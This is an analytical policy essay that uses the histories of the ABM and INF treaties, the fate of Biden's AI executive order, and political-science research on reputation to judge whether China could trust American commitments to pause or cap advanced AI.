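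The dates fit this account only in part. Avangard goes back to the 1980s. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) traces the intensive Soviet work on such weapons to Reagan's 1983 announcement, almost 20 years before the ABM Treaty ended. The Soviet Union flew early versions in 1990. The programme stopped around the time the country broke up, and engineers reportedly revived it in the mid-1990s, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Another flight probably took place in June 2001, six months before Bush gave notice. The Moscow Times (2020) dates serious new investment to 2004. The US exit therefore cannot explain why work on Avangard began, but it may help explain why Russia paid to finish it. Oil prices, which were boosting the Russian budget in those years, may also help explain that decision.

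Russia began developing Sarmat in 2011 to replace a Soviet missile that was wearing out and would have needed replacing even if the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty. The US exit contributed to Sarmat mainly through its effect on START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. But START II was unlikely to take effect even if Bush had stayed in the ABM Treaty.

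The nuclear-powered weapons came later still, and the first reports of Burevestnik tests date from around 2016. Starchak (2026), in *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, writes that Russian planners were motivated by missile defence and by the growing American lead in precise conventional missiles, which no treaty limited. Russian officials feared that the United States might destroy much of their arsenal with conventional weapons and then shoot down the few missiles that remained. Russian disappointment grew after 2010, when New START did not cover the conventional weapons and talks on missile defence collapsed.

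CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* rejects the Russian argument, citing Putin's assurances from 2001. It adds that the American defences were meant to stop missiles from states such as North Korea, and that the United States made concessions to Russia in New START, including a ban on converting offensive missile launchers to hold interceptors. The numbers support this view, since by 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, while Russia was allowed 1,550 deployed warheads.

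The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours missile defence, argues that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fed the arms race. It cites a senior Soviet military official who indicated that the treaty seemed to have allowed the Soviet Union considerably more offensive nuclear weapons than it would otherwise have had. It also quotes an analyst who thought the treaty had spared the Soviet Union an expensive competition in defences, leaving it more to invest in other weapons, including long-range missiles. Both sides did add thousands of warheads in the decade after 1972. But the agreement that accompanied the treaty limited missiles and not warheads, so the growth is weak evidence about the effects of limiting defences.

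Events since 2025 have made the Russian complaint more reasonable. Trump's Golden Dome programme is meant to defend the United States against great powers as well as smaller states, and it includes plans for interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would have banned. Bush had told Putin that leaving the treaty would not undermine Russian security, and he may well have meant it, but his assurance did not bind later presidents as the treaty would have until one of them gave notice of withdrawal.

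China was never a party to the ABM Treaty, and its foreign ministry said little in December 2001, although it had objected to American missile defences for years. Chinese officials have since argued that these defences oblige China to build up its forces to preserve its ability to retaliate after an attack. This argument is stronger for China than for Russia, because China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States in 2002, so even a few dozen interceptors might have mattered. The timing supports the argument less well, since China was testing a new generation of mobile long-range missiles by 1999, before the American withdrawal, and did not start building hundreds of new missile silos until around 2020. Missile defence was probably one reason for that build-up, but China had also become far richer and its relations with the United States had worsened.

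### How Russia broke the INF Treaty

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could hit most of Western Europe but not the United States. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy similar American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. Each country inspected the other's bases and factories, but the treaty provided for inspections only until 2001.

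Russia had lost interest in the INF Treaty by the mid-2000s. Its officials were asking as early as 2004 whether the United States wanted to leave the treaty together, according to an account of the American case in The Moscow Times (2019). American intelligence agencies believe that Russia secretly began developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, at about the same time.

Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia did this, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test looked permissible, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

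The United States was slow to act on signs that Russia was violating the INF Treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials noticed suspicious activity by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and published a formal finding of a violation in July 2014. Russia apparently began deploying the missile at issue in December 2016. At first it would not acknowledge that the missile existed. After the United States published its name in late 2017, Russia admitted having the missile but said it flew less than 480 km.

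Russia in turn accused the United States of a violation, saying that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles from land. The launchers were closely related to ones that fire cruise missiles from ships. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers could not be converted. American officials refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. They said, correctly, that inspecting a missile could not reveal how far it flies, but the reported offer also included a demonstration of its range.

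### Two administrations, one finding

Administrations of both parties found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. Barack Obama's State Department published the finding three times, and Donald Trump's repeated it in 2017 and 2018, though the intelligence behind it was never made public in full. The two administrations' policies also matched for a while. In December 2017 the Trump administration said it valued the treaty and would put pressure on Russia to return to compliance. It imposed economic measures and began research on an equivalent American missile. The treaty allowed such research as long as the missile was not built or tested.

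In October 2018, Trump suddenly announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. No election had taken place since the earlier policy, but John Bolton had become national security adviser that April. Bolton had long wanted to end the treaty, and he had worked on the ABM withdrawal in Bush's State Department. The timing suggests that a change of advisers can also cause a type shift, a change in what a government wants.

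NATO supported the U.S. withdrawal from the INF Treaty. In August 2019 its members blamed Russia for the treaty's end, in a statement quoted by the U.S. Department of War. For months they had urged Russia to comply so that the treaty could survive, and they said they did not plan to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Few of them had objected to the ABM withdrawal, but one European diplomat described that silence as resignation. Support for the INF withdrawal was much firmer because the allies accepted that Russia had cheated.

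Trump's other reason for leaving the INF Treaty was China, which had never joined it. Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. The United States could not legally deploy the same kinds of missile on land in Asia. This had hardly mattered when the treaty was signed in 1987, because China's missile force was small.

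It is unclear whether Trump would have left the INF Treaty because of Russia alone. The Obama administration stayed in the treaty for two and a half years after announcing the violation, and James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the missile gave Russia no "significant military advantage". But Russia had since deployed more of the missiles, and the diplomatic campaign had achieved nothing. China probably affected the timing and made the administration less interested in a compromise.

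### After the INF Treaty

Putin offered in 2019 not to deploy missiles of the ranges banned by the INF Treaty in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO turned him down because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. The United States showed more interest in limiting such missiles in early 2022, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended the talks.

American deployments then began mainly in Asia. In 2024 the Army sent Typhon, a ground launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines. In July 2025 it took Typhon and a hypersonic missile to Australia for the first time. The new Precision Strike Missile was originally designed to fly 499 km, just inside the treaty limit, but the Army tested it beyond that distance in October 2021.

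On 4 August 2025, Russia announced that it was abandoning its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). By then it had four or five battalions of the 9M729 missile and had attacked Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile that can reach any part of Europe. Russia and the United States are now both building weapons that the INF Treaty had banned, but Russia started while the ban was still in force.

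### Whether a lawful exit breaks a promise

Defenders of the two withdrawals say that the United States kept its word. Both treaties let a party leave after six months' notice, which the United States gave each time. It also kept to the limits while it was leaving. In October 2001, before giving notice, the Pentagon postponed tests that might have violated the ABM Treaty. On this view, the United States had promised to respect the limits until six months after it gave notice. Russia signed the same terms, and even Putin agreed that the ABM Treaty gave the United States a right to withdraw.

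The case is even stronger for the INF Treaty. International law allows a country to suspend a treaty after the other side seriously breaches it, and a promise of mutual disarmament does not oblige one country to disarm alone. If the United States had stayed in the treaty regardless of what Russia did, its promises would have been more durable, but Russia would have had little reason to keep its own.

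The ABM Treaty allowed a party to withdraw only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it let that party decide whether they had. In 2001 Senator Joe Biden had a good argument that the threat was still too distant to meet this condition. But no court or commission could overrule Bush, so the condition did little more than oblige him to give reasons.

A broader objection does not depend on the treaties' wording. Both treaties were supposed to last indefinitely, and both ended once they became a burden on the United States. The ABM Treaty was little burden while missile defence hardly worked, nor was the INF Treaty while China had few missiles. If a government keeps its promises only while they demand little, its partners cannot plan on those promises lasting, even if it never breaks the law.

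This objection is mostly right, though it overstates how opportunistic the United States was. The ABM Treaty survived a known Soviet violation and the presidency of Reagan, who wanted a missile shield more than any president before him. The United States spent years trying to repair the INF Treaty while Russia was deploying a missile that violated it. One supporter of withdrawal wrote in The Washington Times (2012) that it is "extremely difficult" to leave a ratified agreement, even one with a supreme-interests clause.

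One side is judging compliance and the other duration. The United States has a good record of complying with these treaties, and Russia has a poor one. But each treaty, though meant to be of "unlimited duration", lasted about 30 years, through several changes of the party in power, and then ended on six months' notice. That record gives China much more reason to rely on an American commitment to a one-year AI pause than on one to a permanent ban.

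### What an AI limit would have in common with each treaty

Like the ABM Treaty, an AI limit would restrain a technology that is still improving and that many Americans would see as a way to protect the country. The leading country would give up the most, and it would give up more as the technology improved. A threat from outside the agreement could also give a president a reason to leave, as the fear of missiles from North Korea or Iran did in 2001. For AI, the threat could be a third country or a criminal group with a dangerous system that American officials believed they could counter only by building a stronger one.

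The benefits forgone under an AI limit would probably grow faster than those forgone under the ABM Treaty. Missile defence took decades to become even moderately useful, but AI systems have improved greatly within single presidential terms, so the temptation to leave might arrive much sooner.

Notice of withdrawal would also protect a rival less under an AI cap than it did under the ABM Treaty. When Bush gave notice, the United States still had to dig silos and install interceptors, so Russia had more than two years before the first ones went into the ground in Alaska in 2004. A country leaving an AI cap might already have the chips and data centres it needed, because companies would be using them for permitted work. It could start a previously forbidden training run on the day the notice period ended.

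The INF Treaty is a better guide to cheating than the ABM Treaty. Russia combined two kinds of test that each looked legal, and an AI developer might similarly divide one large training run into several smaller ones, each below the limit. An AI limit would also lead to disputes like the one over the launchers in Romania, because the same chips can run an existing system or train a new one. The United States took about six years to go from first suspecting a violation to publicly accusing Russia. A developer could produce several generations of AI systems in that time, so inspections would have to find violations much faster and continue for as long as the limit did.

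China was not a party to the INF Treaty and built the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. An AI agreement between the United States and China would include the two leading countries from the start. During a short pause, other countries might be too far behind to matter. A permanent ban would give them time to catch up, and one of them could eventually become the outside competitor that China was in 2018.

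The INF Treaty lasted partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed their missiles, so either would have needed years to rebuild its old force. An AI limit would be easier to reverse. Governments could order companies to delete a trained AI system, but a copy fits on a few storage drives, and the researchers would still know how they had made it.

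## American AI commitments before and after January 2025

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the best-known American policy on advanced AI, on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. By comparison, the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years. The order's quick revocation is an obvious reason to doubt any American promise on AI, but how strong a reason depends on what the order promised and to whom, and on what happened to the pledges that Biden's government had made to other countries.

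### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order covered subjects ranging from hiring discrimination to the security of power grids. Section 4.2, on the most powerful models, came closest to limiting AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from the companies that built these models. A company had to tell the government about any large training run under way or planned. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), how it protected them from theft, and the results of its safety tests.

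Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 when Biden signed the order.

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower, so a month would be more realistic.

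Section 4.2 let a company train a model of any size as long as it reported the run. The order was therefore far from a cap, although inspectors checking compliance with a cap would need much the same information.

Biden relied on powers that Congress had given presidents long before. He required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Critics objected that Congress had written the law with factories in mind and had never voted for permanent supervision of software companies. No court ruled on the objection before the order was revoked.

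A separate part of section 4.2 required the commerce secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would report foreign customers who trained large models. This part used emergency economic powers, which require a declared national emergency. Barack Obama had declared the relevant emergency in 2015, over cyberattacks. Trump had extended it to cloud services on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, and Biden built on Trump's order.

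The order contained no promise to any foreign government. It set out "the policy of my Administration", and in its passage on foreign affairs the administration said only that it would promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

### The revocation and the new policy

Trump told a crowd in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's AI executive order on his first day in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 also promised to repeal the order, which it called "dangerous". Any foreign government that followed the campaign knew the order would probably not survive a Trump victory.

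Trump revoked the AI order along with many other Biden measures. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th. The opening paragraphs criticise diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but do not discuss AI. Trump signed a second batch of revocations that March. That document, the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), gives the total in the first list as 78 orders and memoranda.

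On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed a replacement for Biden's order on AI, making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order required his advisers to write an action plan for this policy and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The review was necessary because revoking Biden's order did not by itself undo the work agencies had already completed.

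### What outlasted the order

By the end of October 2024, the Biden White House counted more than 100 completed actions. The table shows the status of the main ones before and after the change of president.

| Part of the policy | Position in January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | Commerce had run a pilot survey and, in September 2024, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports | Ended; the rule never became final |
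| Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies | Commerce had proposed a rule in January 2024 | The rule did not become final, but the emergency behind it stayed in force |
| AI Safety Institute | It had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Commerce renamed it and kept the voluntary testing |
| Technical guidance on AI risks | The government's standards agency had published several guides | The guides remained available; Trump's action plan called for changes to the framework they supplement |
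| Rules for the government's own use of AI | The White House budget office had issued them in March 2024 | The same office replaced them in April 2025 and kept some safeguards for "high-impact" uses |

The AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of an institution that survived under another name. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, within its technical standards agency, to test advanced models and write guidance. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a break with regulation and gave the centre the new tasks of assessing Chinese systems and opposing burdensome foreign rules. But it kept testing American models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and both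 companies continued to work with it.

Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the cyber emergency "remains in effect", so the cloud rules still had a legal basis. But his administration later used export controls to address the same worry, that Chinese developers could rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

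Compulsory reporting by American companies ended, voluntary testing survived, and restrictions on China tightened. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the most fragile parts of American AI policy are those that burden American companies, which are also the parts that an AI limit would depend on. But the reporting rule was also the least finished part of the policy, which could instead explain why it ended. Commerce took more than ten months to propose it and ran out of time to finalize it. A final rule would have been slower to repeal, and companies used to filing the reports might not have objected much.

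### How much the revocation proves

The revocation is weak evidence about treaties. No government had given up anything in return for Executive Order 14110, whereas Iran had made concessions under the nuclear deal. Trump broke no agreement by revoking the order, and he had told voters he would do it. A president who revokes an order that promised nothing to other countries would not necessarily break a binding agreement and risk retaliation.

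Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI is strong evidence about the credibility of policy that presidents make alone. Ending the order took one signature, and nobody could penalize Trump for it. This matters for treaties in one respect. A president might enforce a binding agreement with China through an executive order and the Defense Production Act, and a successor could then put the United States in breach by revoking the order.

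Even so, a new president doesn't always discard the last one's AI policy. Trump signed two orders on AI in his first term, one on research and one on the government's own use of AI, and Biden kept both. Unlike those two, the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025 had become a campaign issue, which suggests that a policy's survival depends on party conflict over it as well as on its legal form. A limit on AI would attract much more attention than a reporting rule.

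Whether a commitment survives a change of administration also depends on its length. If Biden had ordered a one-year pause on 30 October 2023, it would have ended six days before the 2024 election, and Trump would have had nothing to revoke. A permanent ban ordered the same day would have lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it.

### The summit declarations

Two days after Biden signed the order, the United States joined 27 other countries, including China, and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, at the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain. The declaration warned that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories resolved to cooperate on research into the risks and to develop their own policies to address them, but set no deadlines or limits.

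At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, went a little further by signing a statement in which they agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's dangers would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit, in Paris. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement.

Trump never formally withdrew from either declaration, and his government continued some of the work. The United States stayed in the network of government testing institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. In December 2025 the network's members removed "safety" from its name, as Lutnick had done with the American institute. But the promised thresholds did not appear. It is fair to say that the United States ignored most of what it had signed, but so did other signatories. France, which hosted the Paris summit, had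 turned its attention to investment and the public benefits of AI before Trump took office.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. J. D. Vance, the vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Declining to sign a new statement did not break an earlier commitment, although critics often treat the refusal as if it did. But the new administration had made clear within a month of taking office that it did not intend to build on the Bletchley summit.

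A year later the same administration signed the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries, including China. The text contained only voluntary measures, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Signing committed the United States to almost nothing, which makes the two decisions less contradictory than they look. Still, one president's government refused one such text and accepted another within about a year.

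### The Council of Europe convention

The United States also signed a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. The United States had taken part in the negotiations as an observer. Countries that join the treaty must ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including by assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge harmful decisions.

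The convention would not have limited advanced AI even if the United States had ratified it. Its duties apply mainly to public authorities, and each member can choose how to deal with private companies, an option American negotiators had wanted. It does not cover national defence, and China had no part in it.

Biden had four and a half months left in office when his government signed the AI treaty, and he did not complete ratification. Trump has not done so either, and seems to have neither acted on the signature nor formally renounced it. The United States therefore never completed this commitment, so it could not break it. The nuclear test-ban treaty has been in the same position since 1996, with the United States bound only by the weak duty that a signature creates. An AI treaty signed late in a presidency could easily remain unratified as well.

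### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election, Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. The two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. This political commitment was a single sentence, with no inspections, end date or vote in Congress.

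This pledge has the best record of those Biden left behind. Trump has not disowned it, and there is no public sign that either country has broken it. It also had support beyond Biden's own staff. The Pentagon adopted the principle in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and Congress put similar language into a defence law in December 2024.

The pledge that humans would control the decision to launch nuclear weapons was easy to honor. No president is likely to want to hand that decision to a machine, and the United States gains nothing if China does so. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, because the relevant software sits inside their most secret military systems, so the pledge has been kept only in the sense that nobody has shown otherwise. It shows that an outgoing president can make an informal pledge that a hostile successor leaves alone, provided that it requires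 only what the successor would have done anyway. A cap on training would require much more than that.

Biden's talks with China on AI were less durable. He and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the technology's risks. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office, and Trump's government had to start again.

### Changes of course under one president

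American policy has also reversed within a single administration. Export controls on AI chips, which China has long wanted the United States to relax, have changed direction several times since Trump returned to office. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it let the sales resume. In December Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. In November 2026, three days before he was due to meet Xi, his administration tightened the rules.

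Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had spoken of differences between his department and Lutnick's over the chip restrictions. After the November meeting he played them down, telling CNBC that everyone was following the president's instructions, AsiaOne reports. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but Bessent added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own.

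None of these decisions broke a promise to limit AI. But if the same president can relax chip controls in July and tighten them again later, China has reason to doubt any relief offered in return for a limit, even without a change of administration. A written agreement fixing the relief for a year would help, because Trump has so far changed a policy he never promised to keep.

### The September dialogue

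Trump's approach to talks with China shifted within days in September 2026. On 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings from technology executives and some American policymakers that AI could threaten humanity.

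Late the next night, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Each government published the agreement, and the two texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, match closely. They differ most noticeably in the name. The White House text called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House had also announced that both sides had agreed to use the American term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text, published the next day, called it an "AI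 Dialogue" instead.

This disagreement is small, but if "super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for all AI, a ban on superintelligence becomes even harder to define. A later administration could then interpret the ban as broadly or as narrowly as it liked.

Berkowitz points out that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. The agreement therefore set up a dialogue and a channel for messages but left each side free to decide when to use them. A future president could drop the dialogue by not sending anyone. But the channel is easy to maintain and would be useful to any government worried about an accident, so it may well last for the same reason the nuclear statement has.

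The dialogue is also evidence against reading too much into January 2025. Twenty months after revoking Biden's order as a barrier to American dominance, Trump was setting up formal talks with China about AI's risks. A type shift can move policy towards restraint as well as away from it. That would encourage someone who wants an agreement soon, but it doesn't make American policy ten years ahead any easier to predict.

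### The unwritten agreement in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their public positions were as far apart as before. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). However, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed what the word meant.

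Bessent gave the most specific news the following day, when he said in the CNBC interview that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said competition between the two countries would not affect it. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Without a text, even the arrangement's scope is unclear. In an interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described it in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might cover only the order to begin a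 campaign and leave machines to choose every target after that. It is also unclear how much involvement would be enough, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in one minute is involved in some sense. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work in practice.

The agreement was still a change for both countries. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China had both declined to join about 35 countries in a declaration on the responsible use of military AI. But the Pentagon has had rules on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons since 2012, so, as with the nuclear statement, Trump may have promised something close to what his armed forces were already supposed to do.

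The pledge on military AI is the weakest of these in form because it is unwritten. Biden's nuclear statement was a single sentence, but both governments wrote it down, so a later president would have to reject a specific text. A successor to Trump could say in good faith that no agreement on military AI exists, or that it covers only the largest operations, and China could cite only a television interview with the treasury secretary in reply. The same vagueness would protect China if the United States accused it of a violation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would have another chance to put the pledge in writing.

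## How rivals judge the American record

The governments that would have to trust an American pledge on AI have seen the United States leave agreements they belonged to. Russia was the other party to the ABM and INF treaties, and China belonged to the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement when Trump left them. Political scientists have argued for 30 years about whether exits like these make other governments trust a country less.

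### Whether a reputation carries over

Officials have long assumed that breaking one commitment weakens all the others. A 1965 Pentagon memo attributed 70% of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, according to *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016).

Jonathan Mercer disputed this assumption in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). An action creates a reputation only if observers attribute it to the actor's character, and Mercer argued that they mostly do so when the action displeases them. When a rival does something they like, they put it down to circumstances. Mercer was writing about resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a dispute. Applied to promises, his argument implies that Chinese officials would treat an American exit as typical of the United States and explain 30 years of American compliance as convenience.

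Daryl Press was more sceptical still, arguing in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis look at the other side's present power and interests and pay little attention to its past. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, set a deadline for Western troops to leave West Berlin and then let it pass, yet Western leaders took his later threats no less seriously. If Press is right, China would care much less about how the ABM Treaty ended than about what a future president could gain by restarting the AI race.

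Later researchers have mostly found that a country's past behavior matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that countries that act irresolutely are more likely to face new challenges. A critic replied in *The Credibility Myth Revisited* that their study does not measure reputation. The objection is reasonable, because weakness may both make a country back down and invite challenges. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, 2020), a review of newer books, describes a step towards consensus that reputation matters and examines when it matters most.

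Nearly all of this work concerns threats. Only a few researchers have tested whether breaking a promise of restraint makes the next promise less believable.

### Experiments on promises of restraint

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey in which 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, while the rest read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The researchers also varied which country was militarily stronger in the region.

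China's good record with Vietnam raised respondents' belief in its assurance by 0.34 points on a five-point scale and made them about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority made China's threats more believable but lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18 points. The record had a modest effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in how far respondents believed the assurance.

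The result on military power matters for AI because a country with a large lead finds it easier to threaten and harder to reassure, so the United States would need a reputation for restraint more than a weaker country would. Cebul and colleagues mention Muammar Gaddafi, who dismantled Libya's nuclear programme after seeking and receiving assurances that Washington would not push for his overthrow. In 2011 American aircraft joined the campaign that helped to bring him down. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming, which suggests that at least one government draws lessons from promises made to another.

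In the islands experiment, the version of China that broke its word was also the more aggressive one, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the effect of a broken commitment from that of aggression. All 1,515 American respondents read about a massive military build-up by either China or Japan. Half also learned that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

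That extra information cut the share who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the share fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, although a finer four-point scale showed a small, significant drop. Breaking a promise therefore hurt a rival's credibility more than an ally's, as Mercer's account of blame would predict. If Chinese officials judge the United States as these Americans judged China, an American breach would damage American credibility more in Beijing than in London.

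But the broken promise had less effect on other attitudes. Takei also asked about trust in the country's government, trust in its citizens, support for its new policy and willingness to work with its government. Across the two countries, only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant fall, and the fall was no larger for China than for Japan on any measure.

### Polarisation and American reliability

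Neither experiment involved an election. Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, came closer to the problem of changing presidents by studying how people abroad see the division between American parties. In *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (2022), she surveyed about 2,000 British adults on American reliability. Before answering, one group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree on policy, a second read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a third read nothing.

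Reading about disagreement on policy made people 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable partner in the future. It had no clear effect on whether they thought the United States kept its existing commitments or would defend Britain. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the questions. The effects were small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, perhaps partly because opinion was already poor. Most people who read nothing thought the United States no longer maintained its commitments to foreign countries.

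In Myrick's survey, British respondents who thought about party conflict became more doubtful about future agreements with the United States, but not about the protection they already had. This pattern fits the difference between a short pledge and a long one. A rival might react more strongly than a close ally, but Myrick did not survey any rivals.

Polarisation also affects which promises presidents make. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), an interview about her later book, Myrick said that presidents increasingly choose weaker forms, such as executive agreements and non-binding commitments, because they cannot find votes in the other party. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to a foreign crisis. They tended to approve of the response if the president was from their own party and disapprove of the same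 response if the president was from the other party. Voters like these would not reliably punish a president for leaving an agreement, which weakens the domestic penalty that is supposed to make democratic promises credible.

Myrick added that American foreign policy is still less polarised than that of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and that both parties support investment in technological competition with other great powers. This bipartisan support may not help an AI limit. It would reduce the risk that one party abandons the limit simply because the other negotiated it, but it would also give presidents of either party a popular reason to withdraw from it.

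### What citizens can tell us about leaders

A survey experiment can show whether one piece of information changes people's minds when everything else stays the same, but not how much that information would influence Xi Jinping, who has intelligence reports, advisers and years of dealing with American presidents. Cebul and colleagues note that political elites tend to be more patient than the public and better at anticipating an opponent's actions. The researchers expect leaders to react in the same direction as citizens, though perhaps not to the same degree.

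Researchers often defend such surveys by arguing that public opinion shapes foreign policy, because voters choose leaders and leaders anticipate voters' reactions. Both influences are much weaker in China, and none of the participants in these experiments were Chinese. The two studies of assurances measured what Americans think of China's promises, so they are arguably better evidence about whether Washington would trust Beijing than about whether Beijing would trust Washington. They also did not test a lawful withdrawal after notice, which is what the United States has usually done.

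### How governments have reacted to exits

Records of treaty-making avoid some of these problems because they show what governments did. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) collected all ratifications and withdrawals for multilateral treaties in the United Nations' register between 1945 and 2010. Governments ratified treaties 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally 572 times, or less than once for every hundred ratifications.

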